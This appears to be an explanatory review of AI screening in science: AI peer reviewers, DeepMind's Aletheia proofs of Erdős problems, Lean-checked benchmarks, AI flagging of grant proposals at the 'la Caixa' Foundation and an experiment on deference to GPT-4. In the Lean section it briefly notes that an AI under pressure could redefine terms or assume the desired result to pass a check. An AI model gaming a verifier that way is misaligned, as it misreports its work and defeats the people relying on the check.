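The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct points tended to be more important. Only GPT-5.2's overall lead over the best human is statistically significant.

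That lead is hard to interpret because the AI reviewers could make no more than five criticisms per paper, whereas human reviews contained nearly nine on average. The limit raises the share of significant points, since a reviewer allowed only five criticisms will leave out typos, though Kim and colleagues regard it as a handicap for the AI. The best human reviewers had more ratings that passed all three tests, with 544 against 259 for GPT-5.2. An editor who wants a short list of serious concerns might therefore prefer GPT-5.2, but an author who wants to find every problem would still want the human reviewer.

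In their comments, the scientists most often complained that the AI reviewers didn't know a field's customs. GPT-5.2, for instance, criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing details that researchers at CERN normally keep in-house. In another 37 comments, scientists pointed out that the paper contained something an AI reviewer had called missing. Claude Opus 4.5 faulted a study of air pollution for failing to correct a known bias, although the paper gave the correction in an equation. But the AI reviewers also checked statistics closely and read the submitted code, which one scientist admitted to rarely having time for.

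When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two different AI reviewers of the same paper, 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same thing, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Together, the three AI reviewers covered 83% of the places in a paper that the human reviewers had criticised, but only 46% of the specific criticisms. Three AI reviewers are therefore worth less than three independent opinions, and when all three dislike a paper, they may be raising the same objection. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel looks more useful, because about a quarter of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart, and 82% of those were correct.

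People still disagree when they rate individual criticisms. A second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed with the first on correctness 86% of the time, but on significance only 60%. The kappa for correctness was low, at 0.28, largely because most criticisms were correct. The substantial disagreement was about significance, which is also where the AI reviewers did best.

All 82 papers had already been published in *Nature* or one of its sister journals, so this study has the same limitation as the Agents4Science shortlist. The AI reviewers found real faults in good papers, but the study did not test whether they could identify papers that should not be published or avoid rejecting good ones.

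## Mathematical proofs screened by AI before experts read them

Experts can judge an AI screener more strictly on mathematical proofs than on papers or proposals, because a proof either establishes its conclusion or doesn't. In a study published in early 2026, Google DeepMind tested this kind of screening on problems posed by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists more than 1,200 of Erdős's problems and whether each has been solved.

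### What experts found in 212 screened proofs

DeepMind's research agent, Aletheia, writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, checks it with an AI verifier and revises it. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe what happened when the team gave it 700 problems that Bloom's website marked as open. For 212 of them, Aletheia produced a proof that passed the verifier. A first round of human reading cut these to 27 promising candidates, and closer checking left 13. The full set of grades shows where the rest went:

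| Experts' verdict | Proofs | Share of the 200 with a clear verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct for the problem Erdős intended | 13 | 6.5% |
| Correct as intended, and new | 4 | 2% |

The 63 technically correct proofs include the 13, which include the four. Another 12 proofs stayed ambiguous.

The other nine of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. The tables in the paper's latest version list four new solutions and nine old ones, because that version moves Problem 935 to the rediscoveries. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also counts four new solutions. The paper's abstract still says five new and eight old, as do many other accounts. Two of the four new solutions, to Problems 654 and 1040, are only partial. Each problem had more than one question or version, and Aletheia got one right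 and another wrong.

A screen's yield is the share of passed candidates that experts find worthwhile. The yield here is 6.1% (13 of 212) if a worthwhile proof only has to solve the intended problem, and 1.9% if its result must also be new. Experts therefore had to read about 16 proofs for each one that solved the intended problem, and 53 for each one whose result was also new.

A low yield is understandable when nearly every attempt on an open problem fails. The 137 flawed proofs are harder to excuse, because the verifier was meant to catch them. They do show that the experts weren't simply deferring to the verifier. It had approved every proof they received, and they still rejected two-thirds of those they could grade.

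The experts also had to decide how wrong a proof could be and still count as correct. For Problem 652, Aletheia relied on a 1992 theorem that the team could not find, but the argument worked once people replaced the exponents with those from a similar 1998 theorem. The solution to Problem 1051 contained a minor error about strict inequalities. Most mathematicians would forgive both errors, but another group of graders might apply a different standard and get a slightly different yield.

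### Correct proofs the verifier may have thrown away

Yield describes only the proofs that passed the AI screening. No proof passed for the other 488 problems, and a yield of 6.1% is possible whether the verifier is perfect or useless.

The experts would have seen the same 13 worthwhile proofs whether the verifier screened well or no better than chance. If it discarded no worthwhile proofs, it found all 13 that existed and cut the experts' reading by 70%. If it discarded 30, worthwhile proofs were as common among the 488 rejects as among the 212 passes, and the team could have done as well by choosing 212 problems at random.

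As with the Agents4Science shortlist, telling the two cases apart would require grading a random sample of rejected proofs alongside those that passed, without the graders knowing which were which. The sample should come from finished proofs that the verifier rejected, since the verifier had nothing to reject when Aletheia never found an argument.

Because worthwhile proofs are so rare, the sample would have to be large. If experts read 100 of 488 rejected proofs and found none worthwhile, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 13 of the 488 were worthwhile. That would show only that the verifier had kept more than half of the worthwhile proofs. To be equally confident that it had rejected fewer than four, they would have to read 257 and again find none.

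Checking whether the verifier discards valid proofs takes much less reading than checking whether it discards proofs that also solve the problem Erdős intended, because valid proofs are more common. If a tenth of the rejected proofs were valid, a sample of 30 would very probably include at least one. Checking for valid proofs is also fairer, since the verifier is supposed to judge validity and may not have been given any information about what Erdős intended.

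Feng and colleagues list six problems, including 728 and 729, that other AI systems solved and that are not among the 13, so more problems were solvable than Aletheia's results suggest. This is only weak evidence that the verifier rejected good proofs, because Aletheia may have found no proof of those six, or only bad ones. Someone would have to read the rejected drafts to find out.

### Valid proofs of the wrong problem

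Of the 63 technically correct proofs, 50 were mathematically empty. They proved a trivial reading of the problem or otherwise missed what Erdős had been asking. A verifier that judged validity perfectly would have passed all 50. Experts would have read 63 proofs instead of 200 and found the same 13 worthwhile ones, a yield of 21%.

Problem 728 shows why that second judgement is so hard to hand over. The problem is to find how large the gap a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! exactly, where ! denotes a factorial, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Without limits on a and b, the question is trivial because setting a equal to n makes the gap equal to b and the two expressions identical, so the gap can be arbitrarily large. Erdős presumably wanted to exclude such answers, but the statement on Bloom's website didn't make clear how. A note in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*,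 which states the problem in computer-checkable form, describes the website's version as simpler and trivial.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes a proof by two AI systems that Kevin Barreto announced on 4 January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an informal argument, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, turned it into a formal proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Because the steps had already been checked, participants on the website's forum asked whether Barreto had proved the right statement, and decided that he had only a partial result.

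By then the forum had also worked out which version should count as the problem. That version keeps a and b well below n and requires a gap close to a chosen multiple of the logarithm of n. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version. It could, and Aristotle produced a new Lean proof on 6 January.

Both proofs were valid, and checking their steps would not have shown that only the second one solved the problem. GPT-5.2 Pro might also have picked the right reading if asked, but its choice would have needed checking. Erdős was dead and the written statement was vague, so the only available standard was how mathematicians who knew the subject understood the question. An AI judge of intended meaning could be useful, but its accuracy would still have to be measured against the judgment of such experts.

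A screener who compares a proof with Erdős's own statement of the problem can still miss an error in that statement. Aletheia correctly solved Problem 75, about infinite graphs, as stated on Bloom's website, which had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. After consulting outside experts, Feng and colleagues discovered that Erdős had left out a condition on the size of the graph in that paper, although he had stated the problem correctly elsewhere.

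### Lean takes over the test of validity

Later in 2026, machine-checked proofs became common enough to replace AI verifiers for some of this work. An AI verifier can misjudge a proof. Lean's kernel, the small program that does the checking, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms, so people can rely on its acceptances without first measuring how often it agrees with mathematicians about validity.

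In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) built an evaluation on this basis for the research group Epoch AI. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, and the AI had to submit a Lean proof of each conjecture or of its negation. A program called Comparator then checked that the submission proved exactly the stated conjecture. It rejects submissions that redefine a term to make the conjecture trivially true or add the desired result as an assumption, as an AI under pressure to succeed could do.

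Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, and the others settled none. Further attempts with larger budgets raised Astra's total to five. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 had been solved, many of them by proofs that OpenAI released together that month.

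In this evaluation, people also settled the formal statement of each problem before any model began, so a model could not solve an easier interpretation of the problem instead. In the Aletheia study, people had to work out afterwards which problem each proof had solved. Most of the 68 statements came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. Where the library offered several versions, Bloom picked the one that represented the problem best. AI wrote the other 18 statements, and Bloom checked that each one matched the original problem. People therefore had to compare short statements with their sources instead of searching long proofs for errors.

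If a formal statement misstates the original problem, though, proving it does not solve that problem. Epoch AI's staff acknowledged in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that they were not Lean experts and were looking for more reviewers. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) write in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey whose senior contributors include the mathematician Terence Tao, that a translation into formal language can pass every automatic check and still change a problem's meaning.

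The answer to Problem 741 depends on the meaning of "density", which mathematicians can define in several ways. Adamczewski and Bloom recount that an AI agent in an earlier project disproved the conjecture under one definition and proved it under another, while a third version remained open. Lean could confirm both results without contradiction, but someone still had to decide what they meant for the problem Erdős had posed.

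Screening with Lean can also miss good candidates, though in a different way. A proof that fails to compile may contain a good idea that the AI couldn't formalise, perhaps because Lean's library lacks a standard result that the argument needs. An OpenAI model's proof settling the unit distance conjecture, another Erdős problem, took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics. Epoch AI reports that the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that the written proof could cite. In the benchmark run, Astra's other 66 attempts all ran out of money without a verified proof, and the score doesn't show how many had reached a correct argument. An audit would still be worth doing, but the experts would be looking for sound reasoning in unfinished drafts.

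Not every AI proof came in Lean, and OpenAI's mass release is the largest example. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 results, of which 42% had a complete Lean certificate. Checking the others, more than 200 results, still depended at least partly on people reading them. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. Even for the certified results, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

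### What is left for people to judge

Checking whether a proof is new requires searching the literature, which can take a long time. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that Problem 397, one of the Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro proved in January, had been a question in a 2012 selection test for China's Mathematical Olympiad team. For Problem 728, a forum participant with a good record of finding earlier solutions found none. But when others asked the mathematician Carl Pomerance, he replied that modifying his own 2015 argument should give a similar result, and then wrote it up.

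An AI may also reproduce a proof from its training data without citing it, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". On Problem 75, another of DeepMind's models proved a stronger version of the result by essentially the same argument as a 1982 paper. Even after going through the logs, the team had trouble telling whether the model had rediscovered the argument or reproduced it from training data. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't resolve this question, because a copied proof compiles as well as an original one.

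Whether a result is interesting is a separate question. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they had settled were open because they were obscure rather than hard. Bloom tried to avoid this by choosing only conjectures that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. He calls the selection very personal, and seven of the 68 conjectures concern Sidon sets, a favourite topic of his.

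One alternative is to have experts judge every aspect of a proof together. In the second round of First Proof, a project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, thirty referees reviewed 39 AI-written solutions to ten research problems. The review was double-blind, with two or three referees per solution, and covered novelty, exposition and citations as well as correctness. Such reviews provide more information than a pass from Lean, but they are subjective and must be repeated for each new system. Reviewing ten problems this way takes about as much expert labour as a field can spare, and reviewing 700 would be infeasible. Checking validity by machine first would let referees spend their time on the other criteria.

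The work left for experts is still slow. Astra disproved Problem 74 six times, and nobody doubted that the proofs were correct, but mathematicians had yet to work out which of the ideas in them were new. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought the six proofs contained three distinct arguments, and they expected a proper opinion to take time.

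## A research funder where AI flags weak proposals and two people decide

At Agents4Science and in the Erdős study, people read only what an AI had passed. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity in Barcelona, does the reverse in its main biomedical grant programme. Its AI picks out the proposals that look weakest, and two experienced evaluators read each one before the Foundation can reject it. The other proposals go straight to peer review.

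The programme, CaixaResearch Health, funds three-year projects led from Spain or Portugal, with up to €500,000 for a single organisation and up to €1 million for a consortium. In recent years between 4% and 7% of applicants have won a grant. At least three outside experts score each proposal from 1 to 8. The best 17 or 18 in each of five fields go on to interviews, and selection committees choose the winners. The Foundation introduced the AI partly because reviewers complained of receiving immature proposals, and good reviewers tend to refuse to take part when the workload is heavy.

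### How a proposal gets flagged

Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. They all work for the Foundation or its contractors, though they are open about what went wrong.

The system uses three small biomedical language models that classify documents instead of writing them. The contractors trained them on the full texts of past proposals and their peer-review scores, leaving out information about the applicants and their organisations. Each model puts a new proposal into one of three score classes, which in 2023 were below 5.54, from 5.54 to 6.19, and above 6.19.

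The system flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. In a 2022 trial with 546 proposals, at least one model chose the bottom class for 216, at least two for 160, and all three for 116. Requiring unanimity cut the number of flags almost by half compared with flagging on a single model's vote. It protects less against wrong flags than three separate opinions would, because the models learned from the same data and two of them are versions of the same model.

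The models classify a new proposal by its statistical similarities to earlier ones, without a list of criteria. To give evaluators some idea of why a proposal was flagged, the developers run the models again on each section alone, and on the full text with one section left out. They turn each result into a "quality score", which is one minus the probability of the bottom class. In one example, the score rose when they removed the section on ethical and social issues, so that section had been lowering it. The method can show which sections lower the score but not why, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues regard the lack of better explanations as the system's main technical limitation.

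Two evaluators read each proposal that all three models flag. Both have sat on the programme's selection committees and know what it usually funds. If either has a reasonable doubt about removing the proposal, it goes to peer review like any other.

The method needs many past proposals with a similar structure, scored on stable criteria, which the "la Caixa" Foundation's innovation programme did not have. In its 2026 guidelines for another call, HealthCare Research, the Foundation describes an eligibility check with no AI flag, in which its own office reviews formal requirements.

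### Rescue rates

The 2022 trial ran alongside the normal selection process. All 546 proposals went to peer review, flagged or not, so the Foundation could later check how the flagged ones had done. In 2023 the removals became real. The counts since then come from the "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* (2023) and the pages of the same name for 2024, 2025 and 2026. The 2025 pages give only the removals, but a *Nature* article excerpted in Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* adds the number of flags. The rescue rate is the share of flagged proposals that evaluators sent on to peer review:

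| Year | Proposals | Flagged | Rescued | Removed | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 (on paper only) | 26% |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 | 36% |
| 2024 | 580 | not given | not given | 41 | unknown |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 | 38% |
| 2026 | 800 | not given | not given | 78 | unknown |

One more applicant withdrew in 2026 after a flag, and four proposals failed a separate check on format in 2024.

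The 2024 round looks unusual because evaluators removed only 7% of proposals, compared with 13% the year before. In the years with full figures, the models flagged between 17% and 21% of proposals. If they flagged a similar share in 2024, evaluators must have rescued around 60% of the flagged proposals. Otherwise, the models flagged far fewer. Either is possible, because the Foundation retrains the models and may adjust the class boundaries every year.

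These evaluators are clearly not rubber-stamping the AI's verdicts. But the rate for a pair overstates how often one person objects, because either evaluator can rescue a proposal. If the two judged independently in 2025, each could have confirmed 79% of the AI's flags and the pair would still have rescued 38% of the flagged proposals (1 − 0.79² = 0.38).

A rescue rate also does not measure how much evaluators defer to the AI's flag. Measuring that would require comparing them with evaluators who never learn of the flag, for example in a randomised experiment.

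### What became of the rescued proposals

None of the 30 proposals that evaluators rescued in the trial reached the interviews. Normally about 80 proposals get that far, which is 15% of the 546. At that rate, 30 typical proposals would have produced four or five interviews, and the chance of none would have been under 1%. In 2023, one of the 35 rescued proposals reached the interviews, and it did not win a grant. Of the other 395 proposals in peer review that year, 84 (21%) reached the interviews. At that rate, about seven of the rescued proposals would have reached them.

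The flags therefore predicted peer reviewers' opinions fairly well, even for the proposals that evaluators had doubts about. The trial provides the better evidence, because the peer reviewers scored proposals without seeing the AI evaluation. The result doesn't prove that the rescued proposals were bad science, since the models had learned to predict this kind of reviewer's scores. Those scores are also a rough guide. In the 2020 round, the interviews moved the average shortlisted proposal by nearly four places in a list of twelve.

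Rescues also add work, because each rescued proposal needs at least three full reviews. The 35 rescued in 2023 took at least 105 reviews and led to one interview. The 63 removals that year saved at least 189 reviews, but evaluators first had to read all 98 flagged proposals twice, for a total of 196 shorter readings. In 2025, the system saved 228 reviews and required 244 shorter readings. It therefore saves work only to the extent that deciding whether there is reasonable doubt is quicker than writing a review. It surely is quicker, and the Foundation describes the effort as much lower, but it gives no times.

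Many evaluators doubted that the exercise was worth it for a programme of this size. Some suggested drawing lots among the proposals that pass the initial screening. The Foundation answered that about 30% of the proposals reaching peer review were still immature, so a lottery could not guarantee outstanding winners. It also hopes to use the screening in larger programmes, where the savings would be greater.

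### Two winning projects that evaluators rejected

During the trial, evaluators confirmed the removal of two proposals that later won grants through the normal process. All three models had flagged one of them, and none had flagged the other.

Evaluators saw the unflagged proposal only because the trial had them read all 216 proposals that at least one model had put in the bottom class and 13 that no model had. In normal use, a proposal without a flag goes straight to peer review, so only one of these errors would have lost a project its grant. That is one wrong removal in 86. At a success rate of about 5%, 86 proposals picked at random would have included about four winners.

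Carbonell Cortés and colleagues suggest that deference may explain the error on the flagged proposal, because evaluators had an incentive to accept the AI's recommendation. Deference to the AI's actual verdict can't explain the other error, since the models had not recommended removal. Deference could still have contributed if evaluators thought the proposal had been flagged. They knew that the pile contained a few unflagged proposals, but 94% of the proposals in it had at least one model's vote against them. If nobody told the evaluators which proposals were flagged, being in the pile counted against a proposal.

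A likelier explanation for both cases is that the models and the evaluators had learned from the same programme's history, the models from its past scores and the evaluators from sitting on its committees. Both projects differed greatly from what normally succeeds there. Even the peer reviewers were divided about the flagged one, because some thought its impact too local. Hiding the flag would not prevent mistakes that come from this shared history. The evaluators would need to recognise a good project that looks unlike its predecessors to add something the models lack.

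The Foundation told evaluators that the models might flag a proposal just for being unusual or innovative, and that it was their job to spot its value. The evaluators replied that their guidelines should emphasise this much more strongly.

In the trial, the human step did not improve on the AI. Evaluators sent on 30 flagged proposals, none of which won, and removed the only flagged proposal that did. But because only one of the 116 flagged proposals won, they had just one chance to keep a winner, so the trial is weak evidence of how well they would do over many rounds.

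The later rounds can't show how many removed proposals would have won grants, because removed proposals no longer get a score. Between 2023 and 2026 the Foundation removed 258 proposals after a flag. At the trial's rate of one in 86, three of them would have won grants, but that rate is based on a single error, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from none to about 16. To find out, someone would have to review a sample of the removed proposals, as with the proofs that the AI verifier rejected.

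Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect future training data to include removed proposals as examples of the bottom class, even though no peer reviewer has scored them. If evaluators wrongly confirm a flag on an unusual proposal, the next version of the models could learn to flag similar ones with more confidence. Sending a few randomly chosen flagged proposals to peer review each year would provide real scores for training and a running estimate of the error rate.

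### Evaluators' worries about bias

After the trial, the Foundation showed the evaluators the full results at a workshop. The evaluators argued that they might not approach a proposal neutrally if they knew an algorithm had already rejected it, and they discussed not being told in future.

The Foundation accepted that evaluators who know the AI has flagged a proposal are under pressure to agree, because agreeing spares them from having to justify their own decision. But it preferred to keep telling evaluators about the flag, arguing that without it they would have no recommendation to doubt and would need to do something close to a full review. Its main answer to the pressure was that evaluators should keep a flagged proposal whenever they are in doubt, because losing a potentially valuable project is worse than wasting some reviewers' time on a weak one.

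How far this protects a proposal depends on how unequal the costs are. Let p be the chance that a flagged proposal deserves a grant, and suppose that losing a deserving one is R times as bad as reviewing a weak one for nothing. Removing the proposal has an expected cost of p × R, and keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Keeping it is better when

p > 1 / (R + 1)

Suppose an evaluator reading alone would give a proposal a 6% chance, and the flag lowers that estimate to 3%. If R is 20, the threshold is 4.8%, so the flag leads the evaluator to remove a proposal they would otherwise have rescued. If R is 50, the threshold is about 2%, and the evaluator rescues the proposal either way. The flag lowers the estimate equally in both cases, but when one error is treated as so much worse than the other, it no longer changes the decision.

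It isn't obvious how large R should be. The selection process, including interviews, costs about 3% of the programme's funding, and in 2023 this cost was roughly €1,500 per proposal. A grant can be worth €1 million, but when the Foundation discards a good project it funds another instead, so it loses only the difference in quality between the two, which may be small. The applicant's loss is much larger. The "la Caixa" Foundation's *2027 Call* (2026) bars researchers from leading a proposal in 2027 if the content check rejected one they led in 2026. The same ban applies if their proposal scored below 5.50 in peer review, but at least three experts will have assessed that proposal in full.

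The evaluators' incentives also conflict with the Foundation's advice. If they rescue a weak proposal, peer reviewers will give it a low score and the mistake will be on record, but nobody will ever score a good proposal they remove. Instructions can partly counteract this. The rescue rate rose from 26% in the trial to 36% in the first real round, after the workshop had covered the consequences of mistakes, but with about a hundred flagged proposals a year the increase could be due to chance. Evaluators may also have taken more care once their verdicts took effect.

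The Foundation could run a small blind test at little cost. It could give some evaluators a set of proposals, half of them flagged by the AI, without showing which, and compare their verdicts on the flagged proposals with those of colleagues who know about the flags. The trial had only 13 unflagged proposals out of 229, too few for this test.

Evaluators also worried that the models might reproduce past reviewers' prejudices about gender or native language, even without seeing applicants' names. Before the trial, the Foundation had looked for systematic bias in its past evaluations and found no evidence of it. The results pages allow a rough check on gender. Women's proposals failed the eligibility phase less often than men's in 2023 (10% against 15%) and more often in 2026 (11% against 9%). From 2023 to 2026 overall, 10.3% of women's proposals and 10.0% of men's failed. These figures include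 the few format failures and the withdrawal. They also describe the outcome after human review, so they can't rule out a bias in the flags that evaluators corrected. The Foundation could check for this by publishing the flags by gender.

### AI advice and AI decisions in European law

In the 2025 conference abstract *The experience of ”la Caixa” Foundation applying AI tools*, Foundation staff Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz describe an algorithm that detects immature proposals and recommends their exclusion to a human overseer. The difference between recommending an exclusion and deciding on it matters legally as well as practically.

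Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law allows exceptions, for instance when the person gives explicit consent, but the person can then demand human intervention and contest the decision. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues argue that the Foundation complies because human experts review every flag and are entirely free to reject it.

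Having a person make the final decision does not always prevent a process from counting as automated. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to banks. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied a score and the bank decided. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

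The Foundation's evaluators overturned between 26% and 38% of flags in the years with full figures, which is far from almost never. These rescue rates are therefore useful legal evidence as well as a measure of how people respond to the AI. The Foundation's position is somewhat weaker because, by its own account, evaluators carry out only a superficial review, and because no proposal fails on content unless the AI has flagged it. The ruling concerned loans rather than grants, so it is uncertain how far it would apply here.

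The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules on human oversight. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and the system's design must help them stay aware that people tend to rely on it too much. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues conclude that Article 14 does not bind the Foundation because grant screening isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but they still treat the right to override the system as a sensible standard.

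The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funder of basic research, prohibits its reviewers from delegating any of the evaluation. *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (ERC, 2026) prohibits them from having an AI summarise a proposal to avoid reading it in full, or assess its merit in any way, even on their own computer. These rules apply to reviewers, not to a funder's screening of applications, but a flag that predicts low scores would be hard to reconcile with the principle behind them.

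In a British case, by contrast, an AI rejected proposals before anyone read them. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported in September 2026 that CRANE, a publicly funded research network, had used the AI to reject half the proposals in a cybersecurity call. After academics criticised this, CRANE agreed to reassess all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

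The Foundation's applicants had no comparable remedy in 2024. They could not contest a removal that evaluators had confirmed, or resubmit the proposal after feedback. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues call the lack of an appeal their major point of concern. They think this step needs one, even though ordinary peer review doesn't offer it, because the evaluators read the proposals only briefly and have a reason to agree with the AI.

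## A field experiment with AI recommendations to innovation screeners

The "la Caixa" Foundation doesn't know how its evaluators would have judged the flagged proposals without the flag, because it had no comparison group. In 2024, MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social enterprises, hosted an experiment with a comparison group. The experiment also tested whether people follow an AI's recommendation more often when it comes with written reasons.

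### Forty-eight submissions, three conditions

Solve's annual competitions attract thousands of applications, and its staff usually reject about half before any outside judge reads them. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, studied this first round. They randomly picked 48 of the 531 submissions to Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge and asked 228 people which ones should go on to the judges. Each person screened only some of the 48, and together they made 3,002 decisions, about 63 per submission.

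Of the 228 screeners, 72 were experts, meaning they worked for Solve, reviewed for it or sponsored it. The other 156 were community screeners, mostly business undergraduates at the University of Washington. The experts therefore knew Solve but did not necessarily know health care.

A submission must meet five criteria. Solve's staff regard three as objective: whether the product has reached the prototype stage, whether it addresses the challenge, and whether it depends on technology. They regard the other two as subjective: whether the application is complete and clear enough for a reader to work out what the applicant is proposing, and whether it is good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

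OpenAI's GPT-4 assessed each submission on each criterion separately, using one example that had passed and one that had failed the year before. It wrote out its reasoning, then gave a percentage chance that the submission met the criterion. Anything below 75% counted as a fail. Lane and colleagues chose that threshold to match Solve's aim of removing more than half of the submissions. GPT-4 recommended 20 of the 48, and failed 11 on objective criteria and 17 on subjective ones.

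Each screener worked under two of three conditions, in random order:

- No recommendation from the AI.
- A bare recommendation, which gave GPT-4's pass or fail on each criterion.
- The same recommendation with written reasons, about 200 words for each criterion.

Screeners in every condition could open an AI-written summary of the submission, so the control group also had access to some AI output. A timer gave them two and a half minutes per submission. Five full-length sets of reasons come to about 1,000 words, which takes most people about four minutes to read. Few screeners can have read all the reasons in the time allowed, let alone checked them against the application.

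### Pass rates and deference

Screeners passed 68% of submissions without a recommendation, 62% with a bare recommendation and 57% with a recommendation and written reasons. On average, AI assistance lowered the pass rate by nine percentage points. Screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's 54% of the time in the control condition, 73% with the bare recommendation and 75% with reasons. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rose from about 0.14 when screeners decided without GPT-4's influence to about 0.5 when they saw its recommendations.

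The reasons look almost irrelevant in these totals, but the pass rates for each type of recommendation show where they mattered:

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Bare recommendation | With written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (20 submissions) | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on objective criteria (11) | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Fail on subjective criteria (17) | 76% | 56% | 45% |

Adding reasons to GPT-4's recommendations made no detectable difference when it recommended a pass or found an objective fault. On the 17 submissions where it found a subjective fault, the reasons lowered the pass rate by a further 11 or 12 percentage points. Screeners also had to name the criterion a rejected submission had failed. Nearly all the extra rejections among these 17 cited a subjective criterion, so screeners adopted the AI's type of objection as well as its verdict.

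It would be wrong to conclude that people defer most on subjective criteria. Unaided screeners disagreed with GPT-4 far more often there, so there were many more decisions it could change. Deference rates allow for this by dividing each change in the pass rate by the share of unaided screeners who disagreed with GPT-4:

| GPT-4's recommendation | Bare recommendation | With written reasons |
|---|---|---|
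| Pass | 47% | 47% |
| Fail on objective criteria | 56% | 48% |
| Fail on subjective criteria | 27% | 42% |

When the AI gave no reasons for its recommendation, screeners were about half as likely to defer to it on a subjective fault as on an objective one. That seems sensible, since a person can check whether a prototype exists but has little reason to prefer a machine's opinion of quality to their own. Adding written reasons removed most of this extra caution about subjective faults.

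These estimates are less certain than the published standard errors imply. Those errors are about what 3,002 unrelated decisions would give, but each screener made about 13 of the decisions, and the subjective results come from only 17 submissions. Some screeners also worked without AI after a round with it. If they had adopted GPT-4's strictness, comparisons with the control group would understate GPT-4's influence.

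### Experts and community screeners

Lane and colleagues report that the effects were consistent across experts and community screeners. This is true of the overall pass rate, but that rate is a poor test of consistency. A group that follows the AI more closely will pass more of the submissions the AI recommends and fail more of the others, and these changes partly cancel out.

When the results are separated by group, community screeners moved further than experts towards GPT-4's recommendations in all six comparisons. The difference was statistically clear in only one. When GPT-4 recommended a pass and gave reasons, the pass rate rose by 16 points among community screeners and three among experts. On subjective failures, a recommendation without reasons lowered the pass rate by 23 points among community screeners and 12 among experts, but this difference could be due to chance.

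On subjective failures, however, the written reasons lowered experts' pass rate by a further 14 points and community screeners' by 11, so expertise did not appear to reduce the reasons' influence.

Medical research suggests that expertise can help when there is a correct diagnosis. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that non-experts deferred to an AI's wrong diagnoses of skin cancer, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. Solve's experts knew the competition well, but that may not help much in judging whether an unfamiliar health venture is good.

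### What mouse clicks can show about engagement

To measure engagement, Lane and colleagues counted how often each screener clicked on the page while working on a submission. They had these counts for everyone except Solve's own staff. The counts include all clicks, so they don't distinguish reading the AI's reasons from exploring the application.

Screeners who clicked more usually passed fewer submissions. For submissions that GPT-4 had failed on objective criteria, this link was strongest without AI and weakest when the AI gave reasons. Clicking about 2.7 times as much (one unit on the researchers' logarithmic scale) was associated with a pass rate 39 percentage points lower without AI, 22 points lower with a recommendation alone and 11 points lower with a recommendation and reasons.

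The figures don't support the researchers' interpretation of this result, which is that deeper engagement led screeners to overrule the AI, especially when it gave reasons. Among screeners who saw the reasons, those who clicked more were, if anything, less likely to overrule a failure. The difference from the control group did shrink as clicks increased, but a likelier explanation is that unaided screeners who looked around found the missing prototype themselves, so the AI's advice would have added nothing.

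On subjective failures, more clicks were associated with more rejections when the AI's recommendation came without written reasons. The researchers suggest that these screeners were searching for what the AI had objected to, and that written reasons made the search unnecessary. This is plausible, but the link between clicks and rejections was not clearly weaker with reasons than without. Screeners also chose how much to click, so the click counts can't show that engagement caused any decision.

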